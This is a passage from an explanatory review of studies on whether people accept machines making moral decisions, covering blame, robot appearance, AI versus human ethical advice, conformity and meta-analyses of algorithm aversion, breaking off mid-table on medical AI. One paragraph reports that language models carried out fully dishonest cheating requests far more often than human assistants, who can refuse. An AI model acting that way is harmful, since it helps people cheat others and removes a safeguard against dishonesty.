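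A sizeable minority, then, does not blame the machine itself. The mine experiments didn't examine whether this makes them unwilling to let it decide. The obvious test would be to vary whether a named person would answer for the machine's decisions, but none of the experiments discussed so far did this. Telling people that humans could override the computer had no significant effect in the Kramer surveys, but being able to step in is different from having to answer for the result.

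The lack of anyone to hold responsible also can't explain the distrust of AI advisers, because a person still makes the decision and can take the blame. In both large adviser studies, participants said they would blame somebody more for following an AI's advice than for following the same advice from a human. They apparently see relying on the machine as a fault in itself. A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to ignore good advice from a machine, even if she trusts it.

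People sometimes seem more accepting when there is no one to blame. *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2024) describes research on prices that differ between demographic groups, such as higher dating app prices for older users. Consumers tolerated these prices more when an algorithm set them. One possible reason is that discrimination by a person suggests prejudice, while people may assume that an algorithm has none. If so, having no one to blame could make people more tolerant of an unfair price, though it could also make them less tolerant of a fatal operation.

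### How people picture the machine

Most of these experiments describe the machine in a sentence or two and leave participants to imagine the rest. In the mine scenario, the picture beside the text seemed to matter. Participants blamed a mechanical-looking robot differently from the human, but their blame for a humanoid robot with the same description followed the same pattern as their blame for the human. However, the difference between the two robots was not statistically significant when they were compared directly (p = 0.11).

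Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, asked 150 people in a Finnish public library, and then 398 people online, to rate how moral various life-and-death decisions were. A picture beside each case showed the decider: a man, Honda's robot Asimo, or one of two eerily human-looking robots. Participants rated the same decisions as less moral when an eerie robot made them, but treated Asimo much like the man. Perceived agency doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Asimo scored 4.32 out of 7 for agency and the eerie robots scored 4.61 and 4.33. The researchers did not report how much feeling people saw in each.

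In a larger follow-up in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, 624 participants judged the eerie robots more harshly for sacrificing someone to save others, but more favourably for refusing to. The results hardly changed after allowing for how much mind people saw in each robot, but most were only just statistically significant. A second study in the same paper used less realistic images and found no effect. Looks can't be the basic reason for the aversion, because people objected to CompNet and HealthComp without seeing a face.

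Descriptions of an AI can also change how people see it. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults about an imaginary assistant called Corion. They varied whether Corion was described as autonomous (able to set its own goals and turn itself on) and whether it was described as sentient (able to sense and feel). In the second experiment, perceived sentience rose from 6 to 69 out of 100 when participants read that Corion had feelings.

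Attitudes to AI in general changed much less. Describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI as slightly more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy, but never detectably increased support for banning advanced AI. Describing it as sentient increased support for bans in one experiment, reduced it in the next and had no effect in the largest. Pauketat and colleagues didn't ask whether Corion should make moral decisions, so people might still accept a sentient HealthComp more than the original. But if greater autonomy also makes a machine seem more threatening, giving it more of a mind could increase acceptance in some ways and reduce it in others.

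A decider's choice may also affect how people see the decider. In the cliff experiment, Dong and colleagues asked participants to rate each decider's moral agency, meaning its capacity to understand and follow moral norms. Mr Y scored 4.34 out of 5 when he sacrificed himself and 2.68 when he didn't. The AI scored 3.30 and 2.80. A driver who saved himself seemed to have no more moral agency than the AI. This adds to the doubt about whether seeing a mind in a decider leads people to approve of it, or approving of it leads them to see a mind.

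### What would make people object less

The explanations make different predictions about what would reduce the aversion.

| If people object because | The aversion should shrink with |
|---|---|
| they expect the machine to make more mistakes | evidence that it performs better |
| they expect it to weigh only consequences | a decision rule that also respects rights and duties |
| they apply different norms to machines | choices that fit those norms |
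| nobody answers for its decisions | a named person who is responsible |
| they picture something eerie or threatening | a different design or description |
| they think moral decisions require a mind | nothing, unless they come to see a mind in it |

Better performance has the strongest support as a way to reduce objections. That support comes from the side-by-side surgery test, although some participants still preferred the less successful doctor. Changing how the machine decides looks less promising on its own, because people still trusted AI advisers that refused to endorse a killing less than humans who refused. A long record of such advice might help more.

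Chicago Booth suggests that organizations consider giving a human the final say in decisions with a clear moral impact. Almost every explanation in the table implies that this would be popular, because the human has a mind, can catch errors, can consider more than consequences and can take the blame. The people who made up the majority for the advised doctor in the surgery vote could therefore have had different reasons from one another.

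An experiment could separate some of these reasons by asking people about a doctor who is legally responsible for the operation but has to follow the computer's choice. People who mainly want somebody to answer for mistakes should prefer this arrangement to the computer alone, while those who want a human to weigh the case should see little improvement.

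## When do people prefer a machine's moral judgement?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain a moral judgement in ordinary prose. When researchers hide whether a person or a model wrote the explanation, people often like the model's answer at least as much as the person's. By contrast, people who object to a machine deciding on parole or surgery know that it is a machine, and they seldom see how it reasons.

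### Advice with the source hidden

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing somebody at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. A university student had written one passage and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the other. Participants were not told that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed it. On average, they agreed with GPT-4 in about two more pairs than they did with the student, and judged it more intelligent in about three more. They also judged it more trustworthy and more virtuous, though not more compassionate.

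The students set a fairly low standard. The researchers had picked the best answers from a class of 68, but it was an introductory philosophy class, and it isn't hard to explain why armed robbery is wrong. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) set a higher standard by comparing GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 900 people rated advice on 50 of these dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such tests should be treated with caution, given how difficult the column's questions are. Some of the columns may also have appeared before GPT-4o's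 training ended, in which case the model could have learned from Appiah's own answers.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release. To include people who might notice subtle flaws, they recruited 69 business students and a small panel of clergy and academics who specialize in ethics for their pilot study, along with 100 members of the public. When participants saw one answer at a time, they rated GPT-4's advice and Appiah's as about equally useful. When they saw both, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for the public, 55.5% for the experts and 51.3% for the business students, and only the public's preference was statistically significant. Only 11 experts made this comparison, so the study can't show whether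 experts share the preference. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and current models might do better or worse.

### What a label changes

In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people from an online panel into three groups. The first group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They picked the AI 27.4% of the time. The second group read the expert's and the AI's answers, with labels showing which was which, and picked the AI's answer 46.8% of the time. The third group read the same answers without labels and picked the AI's answer 53.7% of the time.

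The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% suggests that people view a chatbot's advice more favourably after reading it, but the groups also answered different questions. The first group said which adviser they would want, while the other two said which answer was more useful to the reader who had written in. Someone can find a chatbot's answer more useful and still want to hear from a person. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

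The comparison between the second and third groups is much cleaner, because both answered the same question about the same texts. Showing the source cost the AI about seven percentage points. That is a real penalty but a small one, and it is the best estimate here of how much people mark down moral advice just because a machine wrote it. (The paper describes the 46.3% of blind choices that went to Appiah as remaining algorithm aversion, but people can't be averse to an algorithm when they don't know which answer it wrote.)

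In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read both answers were less likely to favour the AI than people who had read neither. The four tended to be less emotional questions, such as whether to move unattended beach gear. Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

People may also react to who they think wrote an answer, even when it carries no label. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 153 people verdicts and justifications from other people or from two GPT-3.5 models, which predate GPT-4. Participants guessed who had written each one and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. They tended to agree less with answers they believed came from a machine, whoever had actually written them.

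Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, but people may also conclude that a machine wrote an answer because they dislike it. Garcia's team did not control what participants believed about who wrote the answers, whereas Meincke and colleagues randomly chose which participants saw the labels.

Garcia and colleagues also compared how much participants agreed with answers actually written by humans and by models. On questions with no moral stakes, participants agreed more with the humans. On the most wrenching dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the models, though this was clear only for the more recent model. That model also endorsed such sacrifices less often than the human writers did. Because the agreement score combined the verdict with the reasons for it, participants may have agreed more with the model only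 because it rejected the sacrifice more often. That would fit with the distrust of utilitarian advisers described in the previous section.

### Does writing style explain the high ratings?

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published response to the comparison with students, objects that people may mistake language models' fluent prose for good moral judgement. Aharoni and colleagues had corrected the grammar in both sets of passages and removed phrases such as "In my opinion". But GPT-4's passages were 25% longer on average, at 405 characters against 324. Once participants knew that a computer had written half of the passages, 70% named length as a difference, and 70% named word choice. Aharoni and colleagues say that style and content may be hard to separate, since readers use wording to work out what a writer means.

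One way to test the objection is to make the styles more alike. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, and people still liked its advice about as much as his. Since Appiah is a professional writer, it is hard to argue that GPT-4 matched his ratings only by writing better. The imitation was probably imperfect, though, and participants judged the advice and its delivery together.

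To make an older model's answers look worse, Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite its justifications to be shorter, include typing errors and resemble human examples. A new group of 77 people showed no preference for the rewritten answers in the wrenching dilemmas. This could mean that style produced the preference, but people's preference for the older model's original answers had not been statistically significant, so there may have been little preference to remove.

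Other results from the same study suggest that agreement depended more on an answer's argument than on its style. Length and typing errors affected who participants thought had written an answer, but did not predict whether they agreed with it. Some words did. Participants tended to reject justifications containing "lives" or "save", which often weighed costs against benefits, and to accept those containing "murder".

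Style probably explains some of GPT-4's lead over the students, but it is a weaker explanation for GPT-4's draw with Appiah. Even if style played no part, a high rating would only show that people found the advice good, because none of these experiments had an independent way to tell whether it was.

### Rating the machine higher and choosing a human

People can also prefer to hear from a human even when they know which answer came from a machine and rate it higher. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports this result from four studies of emotional support. In the first three, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to see their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", and received a reply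 that really came from that source. The AI was GPT-4o. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each, and later received replies to one or two of them.

| Study | Participants | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: imagined situations | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Second: imagined situations, students | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
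| Third: human replies selected for quality | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| Fourth: participants' own situations | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The ratings in the first row combine how empathetic the reply was with how it made people feel, while those in the other rows cover only how empathetic and caring it was. The AI also scored higher on making people feel heard.

Participants in the first three studies made 16 or 20 choices each, so most had plenty of chances to notice that they liked the AI's replies, but they still chose humans somewhat more often. This preference was strongest in the third study, where the human replies were better and included some by trained crisis responders, so quality may have had some influence. Participants also varied a lot, and in the first and fourth studies about a quarter of them chose the AI most of the time.

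Participants felt better about replies that seemed to have taken more effort, but they thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. Effort therefore doesn't seem to explain why people value human sympathy. Perhaps they wanted a reply from somebody who could actually care about them, even if that person expressed it less well.

Comforting somebody is different from making a moral judgement, but moral advice shows a similar split. Participants in the Aharoni study preferred GPT-4's explanations in the blind test, but then rated their willingness to ask an AI for moral advice at only 2.38 out of 5. People can like what a machine writes without wanting to consult it, so blind ratings are a poor guide to whether they would accept its advice, let alone its decisions on parole.

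### Following a machine's moral judgement

Advice can influence people even if they say they don't trust its source. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, which was either selfish or generous, but some participants were told it came from a philosopher. People who received selfish advice gave more selfish answers. The stated source made no detectable difference to this effect, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI.

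In a second study, 490 people first tried out a chatbot that gave either useful answers or nonsense. For example, the nonsense version told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. The chatbot then appeared to give advice on a dilemma. People who had seen the nonsense trusted the chatbot less, but its advice influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

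In the third study, all 663 participants received selfish advice with either sensible reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, and sensible reasons did not detectably add to this. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation as long as nothing about it looks obviously wrong. This is a concern if people ought to weigh moral advice for themselves.

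Reasons seemed to matter much more in an experiment in Moscow. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's classic studies, in which people hear several others give the same wrong answer before giving their own. The 165 participants answered dilemmas similar to the trolley problem, with a control group answering without outside influence. In one group, each participant was on a video call with six actors who agreed on answers that went against common moral norms. Two other groups heard the same kind of answers from what they believed was an autonomous AI but was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice. The recordings included brief philosophical reasons in one group and none in the other.

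People conformed measurably less to the AI that gave no reasons than to the human majority, but nearly as much to the AI that gave reasons. On a scale where a lower score means more conformity, the scores were 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but each group had only about 40 people, so the human majority could still have had a noticeably stronger effect. The main analysis also left out the control group, so it doesn't show how much the AI changed what people would have said alone.

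Participants also wrote down each answer privately after saying it aloud. In the group with the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group with the AI that gave reasons. Many people evidently went along with the human majority in public while privately disagreeing. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons changed people's minds. The matching answers are weak evidence for that, because people who feel no pressure to please a machine have little reason to give two different answers.

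The two papers' findings about reasons may differ because the advice was so different. Wanting another $100 for a laptop is easy to understand, and people may ask for a justification only when a verdict seems wrong to them. But this is a guess, since the studies also differed in country, procedure and measure.

### Deciding a moral question or enforcing a rule

People seem more willing to let a machine enforce a moral rule than decide what the rule should be. For example, if a clothing company has promised not to buy from suppliers that use forced labour, someone has to check the suppliers and report any that break the rule. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) calls this work moral compliance. In each of the paper's first four studies, participants read about a company that gave such work to either an AI called Evalu8 or a human executive.

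In the first study, with 259 people, average willingness to buy the company's shoes was 4.88 out of 7 when the AI did the checking and 4.53 when the executive did. The second study found similar differences for milk and T-shirts among 396 Australian students. The third, with 299 people, was about a bank, and participants were also asked whether the arrangement was appropriate, with questions adapted from Bigman and Gray's permissibility scale. The combined score was 5.24 for the AI and 4.21 for the executive. This reverses the gap for CompNet and HealthComp, though the score also included willingness to use the bank.

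Nyilasy and colleagues think people prefer the AI because it has nothing to gain from cheating. In the bank study, participants suspected the executive of ulterior motives more than the AI (4.36 against 3.02), and this was statistically linked to their preference. The fourth study tested this explanation by telling some of its 601 participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit before ethics. If suspicion of humans causes the preference, this information should have shrunk it. The information made people much less willing to buy from the company, but the AI's lead stayed at about 0.3 points. The test is hard to interpret because participants still suspected the human more than the AI even when they had read the same accusation about both.

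The human decision makers chosen for comparison also favoured the AI. These four studies told participants about the financial temptation to relax the rules, and in most of them executives' pay depended on the company's profits. An outside inspector with a fixed salary might have compared better with Evalu8.

The fifth study compared enforcement with decision-making directly. Its 302 participants read about a clothing company that either had already adopted labour standards from outside the company or still had to decide what its standards should be. They used a slider to say whether they thought Evalu8 or a human called Everett would produce more ethical results in the role, from 0 (Everett) to 100 (Evalu8), with 50 favouring neither. The average was 46.9 for enforcing the standards and 34.5 for setting them.

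Both averages are on the human's side of the scale, so on average participants did not prefer the machine even for enforcement. Answers varied so widely that the enforcement average of 46.9 can't be distinguished from an even split, but the decision-making average of 34.5 shows a clear preference for Everett. When participants explained their answers, 35% of those considering enforcement mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those considering decision-making. Just over half of the decision-making group said moral questions need a human.

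So the distinction changes how much people object to a machine, but doesn't by itself make them prefer one. It may also be less clear in practice. For example, a parole board applies rules that somebody else wrote, but it still has to decide what counts as remorse or an acceptable risk.

### When a machine suits people's interests

The belief that machines have no motives can also protect the organizations that use them from blame. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies about gender discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, because they saw less prejudice behind it. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. A company that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to let software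 reject applicants, even though the applicants lose just as much either way. But companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

Given this result, a lack of public anger is poor evidence that a system treats people fairly. The result doesn't show that people approve of algorithmic discrimination or would choose an algorithm to make hiring decisions.

People may also hand a task to a machine because it will do something they would rather not do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Fewer than one in five were honest when they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them profit from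 cheating without telling the machine to lie.

Cheating rose less when participants had to write explicit rules for the machine, so vague instructions seem to matter as well as the use of a machine. In further experiments with language models, people did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked human assistants to, but the machines were much more likely to carry out fully dishonest requests. Human assistants can refuse, and that safeguard weakens if machines replace them. Keeping a human in charge of the machine may not restore it if that person gains from the cheating.

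## Why do studies disagree, and is the aversion fading?

Much of the evidence that people like taking a machine's advice comes from tasks with no moral content. Logg and colleagues had people guess a man's weight from a photograph, forecast songs' chart rankings, or predict how attractive somebody would find a potential date. As in the Kennedy experiment, participants could revise their first estimate after seeing advice, which differed only in whether it was labeled as coming from other people or from an algorithm. Both labels were true, because the advice was an average of many people's estimates.

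| Task | Participants | Weight of "human" advice | Weight of "algorithm" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecasting song rankings | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

People moved further towards the algorithm's advice in all three tasks. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

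The appreciation had limits. In another experiment, 403 people estimating airline passenger numbers chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% picked the algorithm, but only 66% did so when the alternative was their own. The last experiment included 70 US national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source and were less accurate than members of the public who had received the same algorithmic advice. This is worrying for courts and hospitals, where experts receive the advice, although the legal professionals in the Kennedy experiment gave slightly more weight to an algorithm than to a judge.

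Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who are often cited for the opposite view, described resistance to algorithms as common among experts and the public, but their experiments tested reactions to an algorithm's mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen any mistakes either preferred the algorithm or had no clear preference. So the two best-known results in the field are compatible, since someone can trust an algorithm at first and give up on it after an error. Seeing errors doesn't explain the aversion in moral cases, though, because people rejected CompNet as a parole authority without having seen it get anything wrong.

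Two other differences from the moral cases seem more promising as explanations. Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary people instead of experts, and their participants kept control of the final estimate. It would take many more studies to find out whether such differences matter in general.

### How large is the average aversion?

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people. This is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted each result into Cohen's *d*, which compares the gap between two averages with how much individual answers vary:

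$$d = \frac{\text{average response to AI} - \text{average response to human}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The average *d* was −0.21, where a negative value means that people favoured the human. This is a small effect. If we picked at random one person who rated an AI and one who rated a human, the AI would get the higher rating about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. In some of Bigman and Gray's moral cases, *d* was below −1, and at −1 the AI would get the higher rating 24% of the time.

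(The conversion uses a formula from Li, Lai and Wang (2025), who carried out a similar meta-analysis in *From Tools to Agents*. It gives the probability as $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their own average, from 287 results, was −0.15.)

The average effect of −0.21 is a poor guide to any particular decision. *Descriptive Statistics*, the results file published by Zehnle and colleagues, gives a plausible range of −1.20 to 0.78 for the true effect in a new study. That range includes both strong aversion and the appreciation found in the weight-guessing experiment, where *d* was 0.42 in the algorithm's favour. The file also shows how the average changes with the features of a study.

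| What varied | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| Human in the comparison | expert −0.27, non-expert 0.01 |
| AI's autonomy | extensive −0.28, limited −0.05 |
| AI's performance | worse than the human −0.53, equal −0.23, better −0.11 |
| Label | robot −0.83, algorithm −0.24, assistant −0.22, system −0.17 |
| Domain | transport −0.80, legal and public safety −0.45, social welfare −0.40, healthcare −0.19, operations and management −0.12 |

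The factors in the first two rows explain much of the disagreement. The aversion nearly disappears when the human is not an expert or the AI has little autonomy. Both were true in the appreciation experiments, and neither was true in the parole and surgery cases. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.34 lower when an AI acted on its own than when it only gave advice, after controlling for other study features.

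The studies in the table differ in many ways at once, so it can't show that any one feature causes the change. Some figures also rest on very few of the 440 results, only 7 for transport and 13 for robots. The legal and public safety figure is a bit more reliable because it rests on 28. It is more than twice the overall average, which fits the idea that moral decisions provoke more aversion than most.

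### Do more realistic studies find less aversion?

Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion is partly a product of how researchers study it, because effects shrink as studies become more realistic. If so, the objections to CompNet might be much weaker in a real parole system. But comparisons of individual features of realism support this only weakly. The average effect was −0.14 when researchers measured behaviour and −0.23 when they didn't. It was −0.16 with incentives, such as money for good answers, and −0.22 without. In field settings it was slightly more negative than elsewhere. None of these differences was statistically significant.

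Li and colleagues also found more acceptance when participants had an incentive to do well, but less when studies measured what people did or chose rather than their attitudes. The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on behaviour, so it seems premature to assume that the aversion would disappear when people make real decisions.

Average aversion was also stronger when the same people responded to both the AI and the human (−0.38) than when different people responded to each (−0.19). But the surgery test shows that seeing both can also make people more favorable to the machine, if they learn that it performs much better.

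### Capability and personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler account of when people prefer a machine. Its capability–personalization framework predicts that people will prefer AI if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't require personal treatment. If either condition fails, the framework predicts that they will prefer a human.

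To test this, the researchers collected 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated each of the 93 kinds of decision studied on how capable AI seemed compared with humans and how much the decision needed personal treatment. Where AI seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, the average *d* was 0.27 in favour of AI. For all other decisions it was −0.50, in favour of humans. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives examples of both, saying that people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy and job interviews.

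Greater perceived capability was not enough for people to prefer AI. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports an average of −0.43, after removing eight outliers, for decisions where AI seemed more capable but people needed personal treatment. This was about as negative as the average of −0.47 for impersonal tasks where AI seemed less capable. The −0.43 average comes from only 27 results.

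The framework doesn't treat morality as a separate factor. Parole and surgery decisions would probably count as personal because they depend on the details of one person's case, so under the framework, people should reject even a very capable machine. That fits the surgery test when the success rates were equal, but not when HealthComp's rate was much higher and most people chose it, unless the higher rate made the operation seem less personal. More likely, people want personal treatment but will give it up for a large enough improvement in the child's chances.

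Drone strikes are harder to fit into this framework. People don't expect a decision about a strike to account for the target's individual needs, so the framework would have to attribute the aversion to doubts about CompNet's ability. This is possible, because participants in those studies had no success rates to judge it by. But the framework doesn't cover who is responsible for the deaths, or whether a machine should order them at all. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, told MIT that they don't claim capability and personal treatment are the only things that matter.

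People may also disagree about whether a decision is personal. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of a recruiter who sees sorting CVs as routine, while the applicants see their CVs as very personal. A parole board and a prisoner could disagree in the same way, and an outside coder's rating of how personal the decision is would not show that disagreement.

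The coders' ratings may also partly reflect the preference they are supposed to explain, because someone who prefers AI for a task may rate it as more capable for that reason. Some of the studies date from around 2000, when participants would have had a very different idea of what computers could do.

For one of the extra analyses in the supplement, coders also rated how much each decision involved emotions. Where AI seemed more capable, the average *d* was 0.18 for emotional decisions and 0.07 for unemotional ones. Where it seemed less capable, the averages were −0.50 and −0.53. Emotional content therefore made little difference once capability was taken into account, which suggests that people don't generally insist on a decider who can feel. However, an emotional decision isn't necessarily a moral one, so people could still want a decider who can feel for decisions like parole.

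### Can researchers reduce the aversion?

In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average improvement was 0.23, on a scale very similar to *d*. Changing the situation in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an average of 0.55. The researchers recommend further tests of two such changes: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

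An improvement of 0.23 is about the size of the average aversion, but the two figures come from different sets of studies, so they don't show that the interventions would remove it. Of the two recommended changes, telling a parole board that other boards found a program useful gives it some evidence of the program's quality, much as readers of the kidney exchange articles took a computer's current use as a good sign. Describing parole as a more objective task would not make remorse easier to measure, and it might win acceptance by drawing attention away from the part of the decision that people care about.

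### Do attitudes differ between cultures?

The meta-analyses disagree about how acceptance varies between countries. Li and colleagues found acceptance was 0.19 higher in English-speaking countries than elsewhere. Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries with high levels of education and internet use, which makes it doubtful that more exposure to technology always leads to more acceptance.

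*Not all AI is created equal*, from the business school Esade, presents Western societies as generally more sceptical of AI than Eastern ones, citing earlier research by Ana Valenzuela, who works there. Her meta-analysis with Zehnle and Hildebrand doesn't show this. Responses in Asia were 0.11 more negative than in Europe, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 34 of the 440 results came from Asia, and 186 had no region recorded, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

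These comparisons mix moral decisions with many other kinds. The few studies of moral decisions from outside the West don't suggest that the aversion is only Western, since Dong and colleagues' Chinese participants also rated an AI driver below a human one.

### Has the aversion faded?

Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion has clearly declined overall. The average effect, where negative values favour humans, was −0.33 in studies published before 2010, −0.47 in 2010–2014 and −0.42 in 2015–2019, but only −0.12 from 2020 onwards. In the latest studies, people's judgements of AI's competence were no longer negative on average (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still favoured humans. People seem to have accepted that machines can do the work, but are not yet as comfortable with machines doing it.

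Esade says resistance has been falling, especially since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The meta-analysis provides little evidence about that period, because its most recent studies date from 2023 and researchers usually collect data well before publication. The decline may partly reflect changes in what researchers chose to study.

Li and colleagues allowed for many such changes, including how capable the AI was and whether the task was moral. They found that acceptance still rose, but only by about 0.02 a year, and that it was 0.20 lower for moral tasks than for others. Even if acceptance for moral tasks rises at that pace too, it would take about ten years to reach the current level for other tasks.

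The decline in aversion may not extend to moral decisions. Li and colleagues estimated a single trend for all tasks, so their main results don't show whether attitudes to moral decisions are changing. In the Zehnle data, more than half of the results concern operations and management or entertainment and lifestyle, while about one in ten concern law, public safety or social welfare. Average aversion could therefore have fallen substantially without any change in how people feel about computers making parole decisions. Both meta-analyses include medicine and law, so the decline isn't limited to consumer products, but neither has shown it for moral decisions in particular.

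Aversion to machines may fade more slowly for moral decisions than for other kinds. People in the Kramer surveys were more willing to let computers make decisions that they already knew computers made. Most people have now used a chatbot or received a film recommendation from a computer, but few have knowingly had a computer decide whether they go to prison.

Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, come closer to measuring change in attitudes to machines making decisions with serious consequences. They asked representative samples of 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 the same questions about self-driving cars, autonomous surgery, cyber defence and weapons. People who knew more about AI and similar technologies were more supportive of every use except weapons. People who used ride-hailing apps, and so already let someone else drive, were more positive about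 self-driving cars.

Familiarity didn't always increase support, as people were less supportive when a machine would take over something they were used to doing themselves. Attitudes didn't become noticeably warmer between the two surveys, and opposition to the military uses rose slightly. The surveys were only two years apart and both took place before ChatGPT, so they don't rule out a later change. Experiments since then have still found distrust of AI moral advisers, but they used different questions and participants, so their results can't be compared to find a trend. Repeating the parole study with its original wording would be a cheap way to start looking for one.

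## Who do people want to decide in medicine?

Some medical decisions are more openly moral than others. Whether a tissue sample contains cancer is a technical question with a right answer. Choosing a treatment also depends on which risks the patient is willing to take. Deciding who gets the next donor liver, or how to treat someone who can no longer speak, means weighing people's interests or guessing at their wishes. The evidence doesn't show a neat order, with the least objection to machines in diagnosis and the most in organ allocation, as we would expect if people objected mainly on moral grounds. This is partly because researchers have asked about these tasks in different ways.

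Even for diagnosis, most people want a human involved. *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* (Lewis, Groarke and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,518 people in the UK in November 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. About 60% did not support AI diagnosing or ruling out cancer on its own, while 97% supported a pathologist (a doctor who examines tissue) doing so with AI's help.

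### Uniqueness neglect

One influential explanation is uniqueness neglect, the belief that a machine will ignore what is particular about a patient. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, tested this explanation in studies covering conditions from stress to skin cancer. People were less likely to use a service when the provider was a machine, and the reluctance was stronger among those who saw themselves as more unusual. This reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the machine's care as personalized, when the patient was somebody else, or when the machine only supported a human's decision.

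The personalized version is the best evidence for uniqueness neglect, because it changed the belief that is supposed to cause the reluctance. Adding a human decider could reduce reluctance for other reasons, such as giving the patient somebody to blame. The result for other patients is harder to reconcile with the surgery vignettes, where people rated the computer lower even though the patient was a stranger's child. Uniqueness neglect may explain why patients avoid machines, but not why people object to a machine deciding for a stranger.

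Human doctors can also seem to treat everyone alike. In a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, people were more likely to prefer an AI diagnosis if they expected clinicians to overlook their unique characteristics (*Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare*, cited in Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*).

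Three of the Longoni studies led to a dispute about whether people resist a machine that performs better than a doctor. Participants compared two providers on a 7-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the second provider. The first was always human, and the second was either another human or a machine. These are the average scores when the second provider was a machine with the better record:

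| Task | Machine slightly better | Machine much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
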